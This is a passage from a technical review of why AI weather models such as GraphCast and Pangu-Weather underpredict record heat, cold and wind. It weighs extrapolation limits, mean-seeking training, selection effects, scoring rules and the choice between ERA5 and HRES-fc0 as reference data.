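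A network without soil data can only learn the average result of mornings with dry soil and mornings with wet soil. If dry soils become more common, the relationship between the network's inputs and the afternoon temperature changes, even though the physical laws stay the same. The network will then forecast temperatures that are too low, even if it extrapolates perfectly from the inputs it has. This can happen when every input is well within its training range.

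The results on straight lines, plateaus and drift concern unusual inputs, whereas the Geneva–KIT study selected its events by their outcomes. Engelke and colleagues treat extreme inputs and extreme outcomes as separate statistical problems that need different methods. Theory about unusual inputs therefore applies to the record-breaking events only to the extent that their forecasts started from unusual states, and the study did not measure how unusual those states were.

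Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar test inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from training inputs. The classifier scores 0.5 if it cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. Researchers could use the same method to compare atmospheric states two days before the 2020 records with states from the training years. They would also need the score for ordinary days in 2020, because the general warming since 1979 could raise the score for any day that year. If the states that preceded records scored no higher than the ordinary ones, unfamiliar inputs would be an unlikely cause of the errors.

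### Whether a network would produce a soft cap

Zhang and colleagues take the nearly linear growth of the bias to suggest a cap "around the most extreme training observation". GraphCast's design has no such cap, because the network adds a predicted change to the current state and nothing restricts the sum. A network that outputs the new state directly also has no built-in cap at the record if its last step is a weighted sum of internal values, as it usually is.

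A cap at the local record is even harder to explain by GraphCast's design, because the model uses the same parameters everywhere and forecasts higher values in hotter places. To produce such a cap, it would have to learn a separate limit for each place or type of place.

Predicting changes does not make extrapolation easy, however. Xu and colleagues tested a graph neural network, the same broad type as GraphCast, on bodies that attract one another by gravity. The network had to predict each body's next velocity, which is roughly

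next velocity = current velocity + acceleration × time step.

The current velocity enters as a simple sum, which a ReLU network can continue correctly beyond its training data. The acceleration depends non-linearly on masses and distances, and the network predicted poorly when these were outside its training range. It did better when the researchers calculated the non-linear part of the gravity formula and supplied it as an input. GraphCast likewise handles the simple sum by adding a change to the current state, but it still has to learn from examples how physics determines that change.

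A capped model and one that continues in a straight line would also make errors of different sizes. Suppose that two models reproduce x³ perfectly up to x = 2, where the slope is 12. One then stays at 8 and the other continues with that slope:

| x | True value above the training maximum | Shortfall of the capped model | Shortfall of the straight-line model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.26 | 1.26 (100%) | 0.06 (5%) |
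| 2.5 | 7.63 | 7.63 (100%) | 1.63 (21%) |
| 3 | 19 | 19 (100%) | 7 (37%) |

The capped model's error always equals the full margin by which an event exceeds the old record. The straight-line model's error is almost zero just beyond the training range and becomes a growing share of the margin further out. Most weather records beat the old one by a small margin, so straight-line continuation should cause little error in most record forecasts. Its error would also grow faster than the margin, instead of almost in proportion to it. Where the true response flattens, its forecasts would be too high. Linear extrapolation is therefore not a good explanation for what the Geneva–KIT study found.

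Drift towards a constant fits better in one respect, because it would make forecasts of heat too cool and forecasts of cold too warm. In a network that outputs the state of the weather, the constant would be close to an average temperature. GraphCast outputs the change over six hours, so its constant would be the average change, which is close to zero, and its forecasts would tend to keep the current weather. They would then warm too slowly as a heatwave built up and cool too slowly as it ended. GraphCast forecast the end of the 2021 heatwave in western North America well, which is some evidence against strong drift.

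A network could still learn a cap from its training data. After a place reaches its highest temperature in the archive, the next value is always the same or lower, because any higher value would itself be the maximum. Much of this pattern is physical, since maximum temperatures usually occur at the hottest time of day. But a network cannot distinguish the physical limit from one that exists only because the archive ends after 39 years.

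The cyclone experiment may have created a strong version of this effect. When Sun and colleagues deleted the strong tropical storms, they also deleted every example of a storm deepening past the threshold. That may be why the forecast storms almost stopped deepening there.

Such a limit should be much weaker in the full archive, because only a handful of values define the maximum at any one place and the network also learns from hotter places with similar weather. It would lower forecasts near the old record without preventing them from exceeding it, which is a reasonable reading of a "soft" cap. This could explain part of the shortfall on heat records, but not the cold and wind forecasts that stop well short of the old record.

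Without retraining an AI model, researchers could test whether it has a learned limit. They could take a hot day, warm the starting state across a region by one, two and three degrees, and run both the AI model and HRES from each version. If each added degree raised the AI forecast by less as it neared the old record, and HRES did not show the same pattern, the AI model would have a learned limit. A forecast that fell back towards the seasonal average would point to drift instead. The altered states would have to be physically consistent, or the network might respond to the inconsistency rather than the heat.

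### Why the same data need not impose the same limits

The Geneva–KIT researchers expect AI ensembles to have similar difficulties with records because the ensembles train on the same ERA5 data. Shen and Meinshausen give a reason to doubt that inference. They show that two methods trained on identical data can differ in how far they extrapolate if one learns only a typical outcome and the other learns the whole range of outcomes.

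Whether this happens depends on where the randomness enters. Statisticians usually write

Y = g(X) + η,

where g is the unknown curve and η is noise that shifts the outcome up or down. Shen and Meinshausen consider the alternative

Y = g(X + η),

in which the noise shifts the input before the curve acts on it. Let g(x) = x³, let the largest recorded input be 2, and let the noise lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the usual model, the outcomes recorded at x = 2 lie between 7.5 and 8.5 and reveal nothing about the curve beyond 2. In the alternative model they lie between about 3.4 and 15.6, because some of them really belong to inputs as high as 2.5.

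A method that predicts only the average outcome at each input discards information about how outcomes vary around that average. Engression, the method Shen and Meinshausen propose, trains a neural network to reproduce the full spread of outcomes and can use that spread to extend the curve a certain distance beyond the data. This extrapolation is guaranteed only if the curve always rises or always falls. In that case, more noise lets the method extrapolate further.

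Weather resembles the alternative model in that the recorded starting state is an estimate. The real atmosphere always differs from it slightly, so the outcomes in the archive come from a somewhat wider range of states than those recorded. The match is otherwise poor, because the atmosphere does not follow a single rising curve and much of the theory covers only one input variable. Engression therefore does not show that AI ensembles can forecast records, but a shared archive is not enough reason to expect them to fail. GraphCast would lose the extra information in those outcomes because it was trained to minimize the average squared error.

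## Whether forecasting the average explains the underprediction

Training on squared error could also explain the errors on records without any failure to extrapolate. A network that minimizes squared error learns to forecast the average of the outcomes that could follow from its starting state, which is milder than the most extreme of them. *Beyond the record* and Wessel and colleagues both raise this objection to the Geneva–KIT study. If they are right, errors that grow with the record margin are not evidence that the range of the training data limits the forecasts, and the third premise of the extrapolation explanation loses much of its support.

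### Why squared error favours the average

Suppose today's weather leaves a 70 per cent chance of 36 °C tomorrow and a 30 per cent chance of 41 °C. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 37.5 °C. Statisticians call this the conditional mean, because it depends on what the forecaster knows today. For any forecast f, the expected squared error is

(f − 37.5)² + 5.25,

so 37.5 °C scores best, although tomorrow will certainly be either cooler or hotter than that. If the old record is 40 °C, the best-scoring forecast does not predict a record, even though the chance of one is 30 per cent. It is 3.5 °C too low when the record falls and 1.5 °C too high otherwise, and over many such days these errors cancel out.

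Training on absolute error has a similar effect. It favours the median, the middle of the possible outcomes, as Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues. HRES calculates one way the weather could develop, not a mean or median, so on this day it might forecast 36 °C or 41 °C.

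Averaging also blurs maps. With the double penalty for misplaced rain, for example, the forecast that scores best is the conditional mean of the two possible storms, which spreads the rain over two cells. Averaging reduces forecast wind speeds further because the AI models forecast the eastward and northward components separately. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or from the south, the components both average 10, which gives a speed of only about 14.

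Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic AI models are meant to predict the mean and tend to smooth out sharp wind peaks. They still attribute the errors on record-breaking events mainly to extrapolation.

### Why a good forecast looks too weak on extremes

In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the case as an example of judging forecasters only after a disaster. Judging them this way makes always predicting disaster a worthwhile strategy, and even the best possible forecaster can look incompetent.

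They demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts the conditional mean. An "extremist" forecaster knows the same but always adds 2.5 to that mean, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
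|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster over all cases, but does best on the highest outcomes alone. The unpredictable part makes up two-thirds of the variance in this simulation, far more than in a two-day temperature forecast, so the effect on weather forecasts should be smaller.

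The supplement to *Beyond the record* proves that an ideal average forecast is too low, on average, for cases selected because their outcomes exceeded a threshold. The forecast takes into account outcomes both above and below the threshold, while the selected cases include only those above it. Raising the threshold leaves the forecast unchanged but removes the mildest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. The proof does not assume a particular distribution or depend on where the training data end.

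### How large the effect should be

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let X be the temperature anomaly, the difference from normal for the place and date, and write

X = M + e,

where M is the conditional mean and e is the part that nobody could have predicted from the starting data. Assume that M and e are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Among all the cases in which the anomaly turns out to be x, the average of M is x × var(M)/var(X), where var stands for the variance. The forecast therefore falls short on average by

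x × var(e)/var(X).

Lerch and colleagues give the same result for outcomes with a variance of one. If X has a standard deviation of 5 °C and e one of 1.5 °C, the ratio of e's variance to X's is 2.25/25, or 0.09. An ideal forecast is then 1.35 °C too low on average when the anomaly reaches 15 °C, and 1.8 °C too low when it reaches 20 °C. The shortfall grows linearly with the anomaly, the pattern that the Geneva–KIT study attributes to a soft cap.

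However, the slope is much too gentle. If the old record is 15 °C above normal, an event that breaks it by 6 °C has an expected shortfall of 1.9 °C, only about half a degree more than an event that barely breaks it. The AI models' largest bias in two-day forecasts of such heat records was about 5 °C. An unpredictable part of 1.5 °C is also a high assumption for a two-day forecast. On the coarser grid used in *Beyond the record*, GraphCast's typical two-day temperature error over land in 2020 was just under 1 °C.

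But the study's curves combine many places and weather situations, which can make the slope much steeper. Suppose that e has a standard deviation of 1 °C in the 90 per cent of cases that are easy to forecast and 3 °C in the 10 per cent that are hard. M has a standard deviation of about 4.9 °C in both groups.

| Cases | Average shortfall at an anomaly of 15 °C | Average shortfall at an anomaly of 20 °C |
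|---|---|---|
| Easy to forecast | 0.6 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Hard to forecast | 4.1 °C | 5.5 °C |
| Both together | 1.4 °C | 2.7 °C |

The hard cases make up 22 per cent of the events at 15 °C and 40 per cent at 20 °C, because large surprises help produce the largest anomalies. The combined shortfall grows by about 0.26 °C for each degree of anomaly, nearly three times the slope in the uniform example, even though the unpredictable part is slightly smaller overall. In the limit, where the largest events come entirely from surprises, the shortfall would grow by 1 °C per degree, as it would under a cap.

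Geography could have the same effect. A record can be broken by 6 °C only where temperatures vary a lot, so the largest margins on the study's curve probably come from different places than the smallest. *Beyond the record* warns that such mixing can change the curve in either direction.

Either a failure to extrapolate or ideal averaging could therefore produce the shape of the bias curve. A more informative test would use a well-calibrated ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of each forecast, calculate how much underprediction selection alone should cause for each record, and subtract that amount from the observed bias. If the remaining bias grew with the margin by which records were broken, selection would not fully explain the underprediction.

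### What a single realistic run would do

The Geneva–KIT study compared AI models with HRES, which underpredicted the same records much less. Wessel and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to the fact that a single run, unlike an average, does not shrink towards the mean. The simple model can be used to test that claim, with a calculation original to this report.

Represent a single realistic run as M + e′. The run uses the same information as the average forecast, and e′ is a random departure of the same size as e. It is independent of e because the run follows one possible course of the weather and the atmosphere follows another. Assume also that both forecasts face the same truth. Since e′ averages zero whatever the real weather does, it cannot reduce the average shortfall. It only adds scatter:

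| With the standard deviations of 5 °C and 1.5 °C | Ideal average, M | Single run, M + e′ |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all weather | 1.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Average shortfall at an anomaly of 15 °C | 1.35 °C | 1.35 °C |
| RMSE at an anomaly of 15 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Average shortfall at an anomaly of 20 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.8 °C |
| RMSE at an anomaly of 20 °C | 2.3 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Anomalies above 15 °C forecast per 100 that occur | 62 | 100 |

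A single run produces extremes as often as the atmosphere does, but not reliably on the right days. When a record occurs, the run is as likely to be below the conditional mean as above it. In every situation, the run and the conditional mean fall short by the same amount on average. This is true even if the values are not normally distributed, and mixing easy and hard cases does not change it.

Averaging does explain why a model forecasts too few records, as the last row of the table shows. A realistic run forecasts about the right number, as HRES did for cold and wind. The shortfall from averaging should grow with lead time as more of the weather becomes unpredictable. If e had a standard deviation of 3 °C, the ideal average would exceed 15 °C only about 7 times for every 100 real cases.

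FuXi behaved much like this in 2020. *Beyond the record* counted 705 cold records in FuXi's five-day forecasts but only 19 in its ten-day forecasts, compared with 1,084 in ERA5. Between the same lead times, FuXi's wind records fell from 795 to 38, compared with 2,676 in ERA5, but Pangu-Weather's rose slightly, from 1,369 to 1,452. The difference may come from training, because FuXi has a network tuned for days 5–10, whereas Pangu-Weather's networks were trained only on steps of up to a day, which would do little to push them toward the ten-day average.

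Averaging does not explain why HRES had a smaller bias and RMSE than the AI models on the records. In the model, HRES should have had the same bias as an ideal average and a larger RMSE. Something else must have helped HRES or hurt the AI models.

The AI models may have done worse than an ideal forecast of the average would, because of poor extrapolation or for another reason. HRES may also have forecast extremes too often, which would improve its scores on observed records. That is plausible for heat, where HRES forecast about 50 per cent more records than occurred in 2022, but not for cold or wind, where its counts were about right. The comparison may also have been uneven, since the study scored HRES and the AI models against different reference data.

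The assumption of independence is weakest at short lead times. HRES starts from the best available estimate, so it may stay close to the average of the possible outcomes for the first day or two. In that case, HRES would resemble M and have the same shortfall, so something else would still have to explain its advantage.

Wessel and colleagues report that in 2022, HRES lay above the mean of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in more than 80 per cent of heat records. This also conflicts with the idea of HRES as one random run, because the share should have been about half if HRES differed from that mean only by an independent random amount. So either HRES contained information that the ensemble mean lacked, or one of the two had a systematic bias. The ensemble was too cool in many cases, since observed temperatures exceeded all its members far more often than they fell below all of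 them. That test also used HRES's own starting states as the reference data.

Their central criticism is still valid. An average and a single run are different kinds of forecast, and scoring them only on observed records does not show which model is better. But the fact that a single run does not shrink towards the mean does not by itself explain why HRES came closer to the records.

### Tests that do not select by outcome

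Zhang and colleagues knew of the forecaster's dilemma and wrote that an error computed only on observed records should not be the sole criterion. They also made two comparisons that are relevant to the averaging explanation.

One test selected cases in which both the operational GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not the record occurred. Lerch and colleagues recommend this approach because an ideal average forecast has no bias among cases chosen by the forecast. In the simple model, the RMSE on such cases would be 1.5 °C for the average and about 2 °C for the single run. If GraphCast were close to an ideal average, it should therefore have been more accurate than HRES, but HRES was more accurate. *Beyond the record* repeated the test with the standard AI models and found that which model was more accurate for heat depended on the reference data.

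The precision–recall curves are also hard to explain by averaging. The researchers drew them by shifting all of a model's forecasts, which can make up for forecasts that are uniformly too mild. The curves then show how well the model separates days that bring a record from days that do not. An ideal average should do this better than a single run, because a single run departs randomly from the average and so puts some days in the wrong order. But HRES, which is a single run, did better than GraphCast.

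A third reason to doubt the averaging explanation is that the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, when averaging matters least because few different outcomes are possible. If e had a standard deviation of only 0.5 °C, the expected shortfall at an anomaly of 15 °C would be 0.15 °C. The wider gap at short lead times counts against averaging, but it does not establish an extrapolation failure, because that is also when differences in reference data matter most.

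False alarms allow another check on whether the AI models behave like ideal averages. When the conditional mean exceeds the old record and outcomes are equally likely on either side of it, the chance of a record is more than 50 per cent. Fewer than half of an ideal model's forecast records should then be false alarms. Biegert and colleagues give the figures for 2022, with lead times from one to ten days combined:

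| Model | Records forecast per 100 that occurred (heat / cold / wind) | Forecast records that were false alarms (heat / cold / wind) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 / 95 / 99 | 65% / 46% / 62% |
| GraphCast | 60 / 48 / 27 | 50% / 37% / 68% |
| Aurora | 38 / 45 / 15 | 29% / 22% / 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 / 10 / 18 | 50% / 43% / 76% |

Aurora easily passes this check. It forecasts few records and is usually right when it does, as expected of a forecast of the average. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are at the 50 per cent limit for heat and well above it for wind, where they forecast too few records and most of those they do forecast don't occur. A skewed distribution of possible wind speeds could push an average forecast somewhat above 50 per cent, but this is a weaker explanation for Pangu-Weather's 76 per cent, because that model was trained on absolute error, which favours the median over the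 mean. Averaging alone is therefore unlikely to explain these two models' errors on record winds.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a related reason to think that the training goal does not explain every shortcoming of AI weather models. These models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that occurs in the real atmosphere, and some researchers have suggested that forecasting the mean is the cause. The team trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error goal on a simplified chaotic system. Rapid error growth appeared when the training data included the system's small, fast variables at short time steps. The experiment did not concern record-breaking events, but it shows that the behavior of a network trained on squared error also depends on the detail in its training data.

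### How much the scoring method matters

Biegert and colleagues scored the 2022 forecasts on observed records, where false alarms do not count and HRES generally did best. They also used a weighted squared error that covers every day but counts only the part of an error that lies beyond the old record. On that score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. False alarms made up 65 to 86 per cent of HRES's total weighted error, depending on the type of record.

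Like ordinary squared error, the weighted score favours forecasts of the mean. It also counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The penalty is 12 if the forecast is 2 °C above the old record and the outcome is 2 °C below it, but 4 if the forecast is 2 °C below and the outcome is 2 °C above. An emergency service that is more concerned about missed heatwaves than needless warnings would not choose this weighting.

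Gneiting and colleagues proposed a way to compare models without rewarding either kind of forecast. Their method takes a year of forecasts and outcomes at one place and converts each forecast into a set of probabilities. It chooses the probabilities that best fit the outcomes, on the condition that a higher forecast never leads to a lower range of outcomes. It then scores them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

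CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the observed value y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The researchers call the result the potential CRPS because it measures how good a forecast could be after ideal correction.

One simulation compared forecasts of the mean, the median and the 90th percentile of an outcome, all made from the same information. Their RMSEs were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but after the correction all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52. A forecast that is consistently too mild therefore scores no worse on this measure, as long as it puts the days in the right order. Across all weather in 2020, the operational GraphCast beat HRES on pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested, with HRES's own type of analysis as the reference.

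Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the method to extremes by counting only the part of the CRPS beyond a threshold. They tested global forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against ERA5. GraphCast outperformed HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. The ranking changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records. If GraphCast's forecasts became uninformative beyond the old record, its advantage should have shrunk or disappeared there.

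This result seems to contradict the study's precision–recall curves, which also disregard a uniform shift, but the two analyses differ. The recalibration corrects each place separately and can stretch forecasts as well as shift them, and the analyses used different grids and reference data. In the 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues, with HRES's starting states as the truth for all models, the potential score no longer favoured GraphCast throughout. HRES did best at short lead times, while GraphCast and Aurora did better on cold records at medium and long ones. After the researchers separated out calibration errors, the four models were similar in their ability to tell situations apart, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest.

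The AI forecasts therefore contain roughly as much information about coming records as the HRES forecasts do, even when the values they predict are too mild. That counts against a hard cap, which would produce the same forecast for a narrowly broken record and a shattered one. It does not rule out a soft cap, where the network compresses values beyond its training range but keeps the days in order. Recalibration would correct that compression just as it corrects the effect of averaging, so a good potential score does not show why the raw forecasts are too mild.

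It is also uncertain whether forecasters could use this information. The correction is fitted to the same outcomes it then helps to predict, and these include few records at any one place. In 2020, only about a third of grid points had a monthly heat record, and 7 per cent had a cold one. Biegert and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Pangu-Weather and HRES, deriving the correction from 2018–2019 data and applying it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values, but the loss compared with the ideal correction generally grew at more extreme thresholds, especially at short lead times.

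The method can assign probability only to values that occurred in the data used for the correction. A correction based purely on past weather at a place would therefore assign zero probability to any temperature above the highest in that sample. To turn a mild AI forecast into a warning of unprecedented heat, forecasters would need a correction that extends beyond the range of past outcomes, which requires assuming how the relationship between forecast and outcome continues there.

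## How the choice of reference data changes the ranking

Every score also depends on which dataset counts as the real weather, because nobody has a complete measurement of the atmosphere. The AI models forecast heat and cold records better than HRES when all models are scored against ERA5, but worse when all are scored against HRES-fc0. The result for wind records depends less on the choice of dataset.

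### Three versions of what happened

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 are both estimates that rely partly on a physical model. A weather station measures directly, but only at one point.

| | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | Weather station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 31 km | About 9 km | One point |
| Physical model behind it | One version from 2016 for all years | The version in use on the day | None |
| Observations behind the values for 00 and 12 UTC | From 3 hours before to 9 hours after | From 3 hours before to 3 hours after | The reading itself |
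| Consistent history back to 1979 | Yes | No | At some stations |

The two datasets still differ when put on the same grid. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a study of the European storm Ciarán, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues expect the European Centre's operational analysis to keep smaller and stronger weather features than ERA5 even after regridding. HRES-fc0 also changes over time. Lam and colleagues list a new model version from 30 June 2020, halfway through the Geneva–KIT study's main test year.

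HRES-fc0 has no long, consistent history, so researchers take the old records from ERA5 even when they use HRES-fc0 as the ground truth. A "record" in HRES-fc0 is therefore a value that exceeds the ERA5 maximum. Where HRES-fc0 is generally warmer than ERA5, it can exceed that maximum in fairly ordinary weather. *Beyond the record* reports that HRES-fc0's monthly maxima in 2022 were about one standard deviation warmer than ERA5's over the tropical oceans and about one standard deviation cooler over tropical land. As a result, the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

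HRES-fc0 is probably closer to the real weather than ERA5 on average. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Aurora, argues this on the grounds that ERA5 relies on an older physical model. Comparisons with stations also reveal local errors in ERA5, such as a warm bias in Denmark reported in *DANRA* (2025), a paper on a Danish regional reanalysis. The same paper notes that surface wind readings, unlike temperature readings, do not enter the reanalysis directly. Reanalysis winds near the ground therefore depend more on the physical model.

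### Why each model had its own reference

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. This is the usual practice, because HRES scored against ERA5 would have an error from the start of each forecast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanies the forecast archive they used, notes that this disadvantage shrinks with lead time for most variables. For temperature two metres above the ground it persists, probably because of a bias between ERA5 and HRES-fc0.

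*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) warns that AI models may learn ERA5's biases, which go unnoticed if the forecasts are also scored against ERA5.

Identical forecasts of a record can have different biases if the models are scored against different references. Suppose ERA5 gives 40 °C for a record, HRES-fc0 gives 39 °C, and HRES and GraphCast both forecast 38.8 °C. HRES is then 0.2 °C too cool against HRES-fc0, its own reference, and GraphCast is 1.2 °C too cool against ERA5. With a common reference, the two biases would be equal. *Beyond the record* points out that changing a common reference shifts every model's bias on the same events by the same amount, so the difference between models stays the same.

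Choosing the events with ERA5 makes such a gap likely. If ERA5 is sometimes too warm and sometimes too cool, its heat records will include a disproportionate number of the cases where it was too warm. Zhang and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 was slightly milder than ERA5 on ERA5's heat and cold records but more extreme on the records identified from HRES-fc0, and they suggested selection bias as a reason. This effect should grow with the record margin, so some of the AI models' growing bias could come from errors in ERA5, which would affect HRES's scores much less. The study does not estimate how much of the bias comes from these errors.

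HRES also did best in the check with operational AI models, which avoids this mismatch by scoring every model against HRES-fc0. But HRES-fc0 consists of HRES's own starting states. Biegert and colleagues also used it for all models, and they acknowledge that it arguably gives the physics-based model a slight advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not report the opposite check, scoring every model against ERA5.

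### Disagreement about which records occurred

For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat on land in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, all measured against ERA5's maxima for 1979–2017. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both datasets, which is 51 per cent of the ERA5 records and 40 per cent of the HRES-fc0 records. Agreement was better for moderate heat, with corresponding shares of 65 and 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

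Many of the unmatched records occurred on similar days in nearby grid cells, so the datasets disagree more about the exact location and strength of heatwaves than about whether they happened. HRES-fc0 had many more cases in mountains and along coasts, where a finer grid matters most.

*Beyond the record* made the same comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with old records from 1979–2019:

| | Records in ERA5 | Records in HRES-fc0 | Records in both | Share of ERA5's records confirmed |
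|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 7,754 | 4,102 | 2,548 | 33% |
| Cold | 1,084 | 1,214 | 565 | 52% |
| Wind | 2,676 | 5,096 | 1,902 | 71% |

In the Geneva–KIT study, ERA5 has more heat records than HRES-fc0, whereas Wessel and colleagues found the reverse. The two papers differ in year, grid and definition of a record, so neither dataset always has more heat records.

For record heat, the two-day forecasts from all four models match their usual references better than those references, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, match each other. The F1 score measures this agreement as twice the number of records that two sets share, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so it equals 1 for perfect agreement. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 score 0.43 against each other. The three AI models' forecasts score between 0.47 and 0.48 against ERA5, and HRES's forecasts score 0.53 against HRES-fc0.

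### The 2020 comparison with common references

*Beyond the record* then re-ran the Geneva–KIT comparison of HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for 2020. The researchers separately varied the dataset used to identify records and the dataset used as the truth for measuring errors. Each of the four combinations used the same truth for every model.

The re-run is not an exact replication of the original, because its grid spacing is 1.5 degrees instead of 0.25, which averages out many local peaks. Its old records also cover two more years and come from values at two times of day instead of four.

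The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on the records identified from ERA5, in °C for heat and cold and metres per second for wind:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Cold, against ERA5 | Cold, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
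| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, every AI model has a lower error than HRES when the reference is ERA5, but a higher error when it is HRES-fc0. The forecasts and selected events are the same in both columns. The original study's convention is to score HRES against HRES-fc0 and GraphCast against ERA5, which for heat amounts to comparing 0.87 with 1.42. On this grid, using HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5 lowers HRES's error, while GraphCast's error is nearly the same with either reference.

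The ranking also reverses across all weather. Two-day temperature errors are 1.60 °C for HRES and 0.98 °C for GraphCast against ERA5, but 0.96 °C and 1.36 °C against HRES-fc0. The extrapolation explanation is better tested by how much each model's error rises from all weather to records. When ERA5 is used both to identify the heat records and to measure the errors, all four models' errors are about 1.4 times as large on records as across all weather. When HRES-fc0 is used for both, the ratio is 1.2 for HRES and 1.3 to 1.4 for the AI models. Disagreement between the datasets inflates some of these errors, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but they show no dramatic failure of the AI models on record heat.

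The results are less clear for cold records. Measured against ERA5, the AI models' errors roughly double on records, while HRES's error rises by a little over half. With HRES-fc0 in both roles, HRES's error rises slightly more than the AI models' errors.

This weakens the third premise of the extrapolation explanation, that the AI models' errors follow the pattern expected from a failure to extrapolate. The AI models' two-day forecasts did contain too few heat records, between 3,888 and 4,728 compared with 7,754 in ERA5. But the AI models correctly forecast 34 to 38 per cent of ERA5's heat records, weighted by area, while HRES forecast only 25 per cent. HRES probably missed some records because its climate differs from ERA5's, and the AI models may have done better partly because they learned ERA5's climate. For temperature, the finding that AI models fail where the physical model succeeds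 therefore depends on the reference data.

The contrast is more consistent for wind. HRES has the smallest error on observed wind records under all four combinations and at all three lead times tested, although the AI models have smaller errors on wind overall when measured against ERA5. HRES's two-day error on these records is 4 to 32 per cent lower than that of FuXi, the best AI model on them. Against ERA5, the AI models' errors on wind records are 2.5 to 2.7 times their errors across all weather, compared with 2.1 times for HRES.

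HRES's windier climate may account for part of this. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records two days ahead, far more than the 2,676 in ERA5. Three-quarters of those forecast records did not occur in ERA5, so a test on observed records leaves them out. *Beyond the record* also compared errors in cases where both HRES and a given AI model had forecast a wind record. In those cases, each AI model had a smaller error than HRES when measured against ERA5, but the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

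Still, the AI models forecast at most half as many wind records as their own training dataset contains, so changing the reference data does not eliminate the shortfall. The third premise therefore holds for wind as a description of the errors, but smoothing would produce much the same pattern.

### How the reference affects AI ensembles

AI ensembles are just as sensitive to the choice of reference data. *Beyond the record* tested four of them on the year 2022. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, while Google's WeatherNext 2 was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from that.

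Scored against ERA5, all four AI models forecast temperature better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Scored against HRES-fc0, the three ERA5 models had 43 to 61 per cent higher error than the ensemble on two-day temperature forecasts, while WeatherNext 2 had 31 per cent lower error, as measured by CRPS, the error measure for probability forecasts. The three ERA5 models were also mostly worse than the ensemble at forecasting heat just above the old record, but they were better when heat exceeded the record by more, except for GenCast-mini at five days.

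That recovery supports the AI ensembles, but the researchers caution that some of the AI models' growing advantage at larger margins may come from how the thresholds were set. The thresholds come from ERA5 in every test, so models trained on ERA5 share the climate that defines a record, while the physics-based ensemble does not.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles trained on HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. Both clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat when scored against HRES-fc0. The result against ERA5 depended on the score and the time of day. There, the AI ensembles gave better probabilities of a record in forecasts for 12 UTC, three and a half days ahead, but worse ones in forecasts for 00 UTC, three days ahead. Most of their deficit against ERA5 came from records that occurred only in HRES-fc0. The AI ensembles had given these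 records a high probability, which counted as a hit against HRES-fc0 but a false alarm against ERA5. An ERA5-trained version of GenCast, tested on 2020, beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0.

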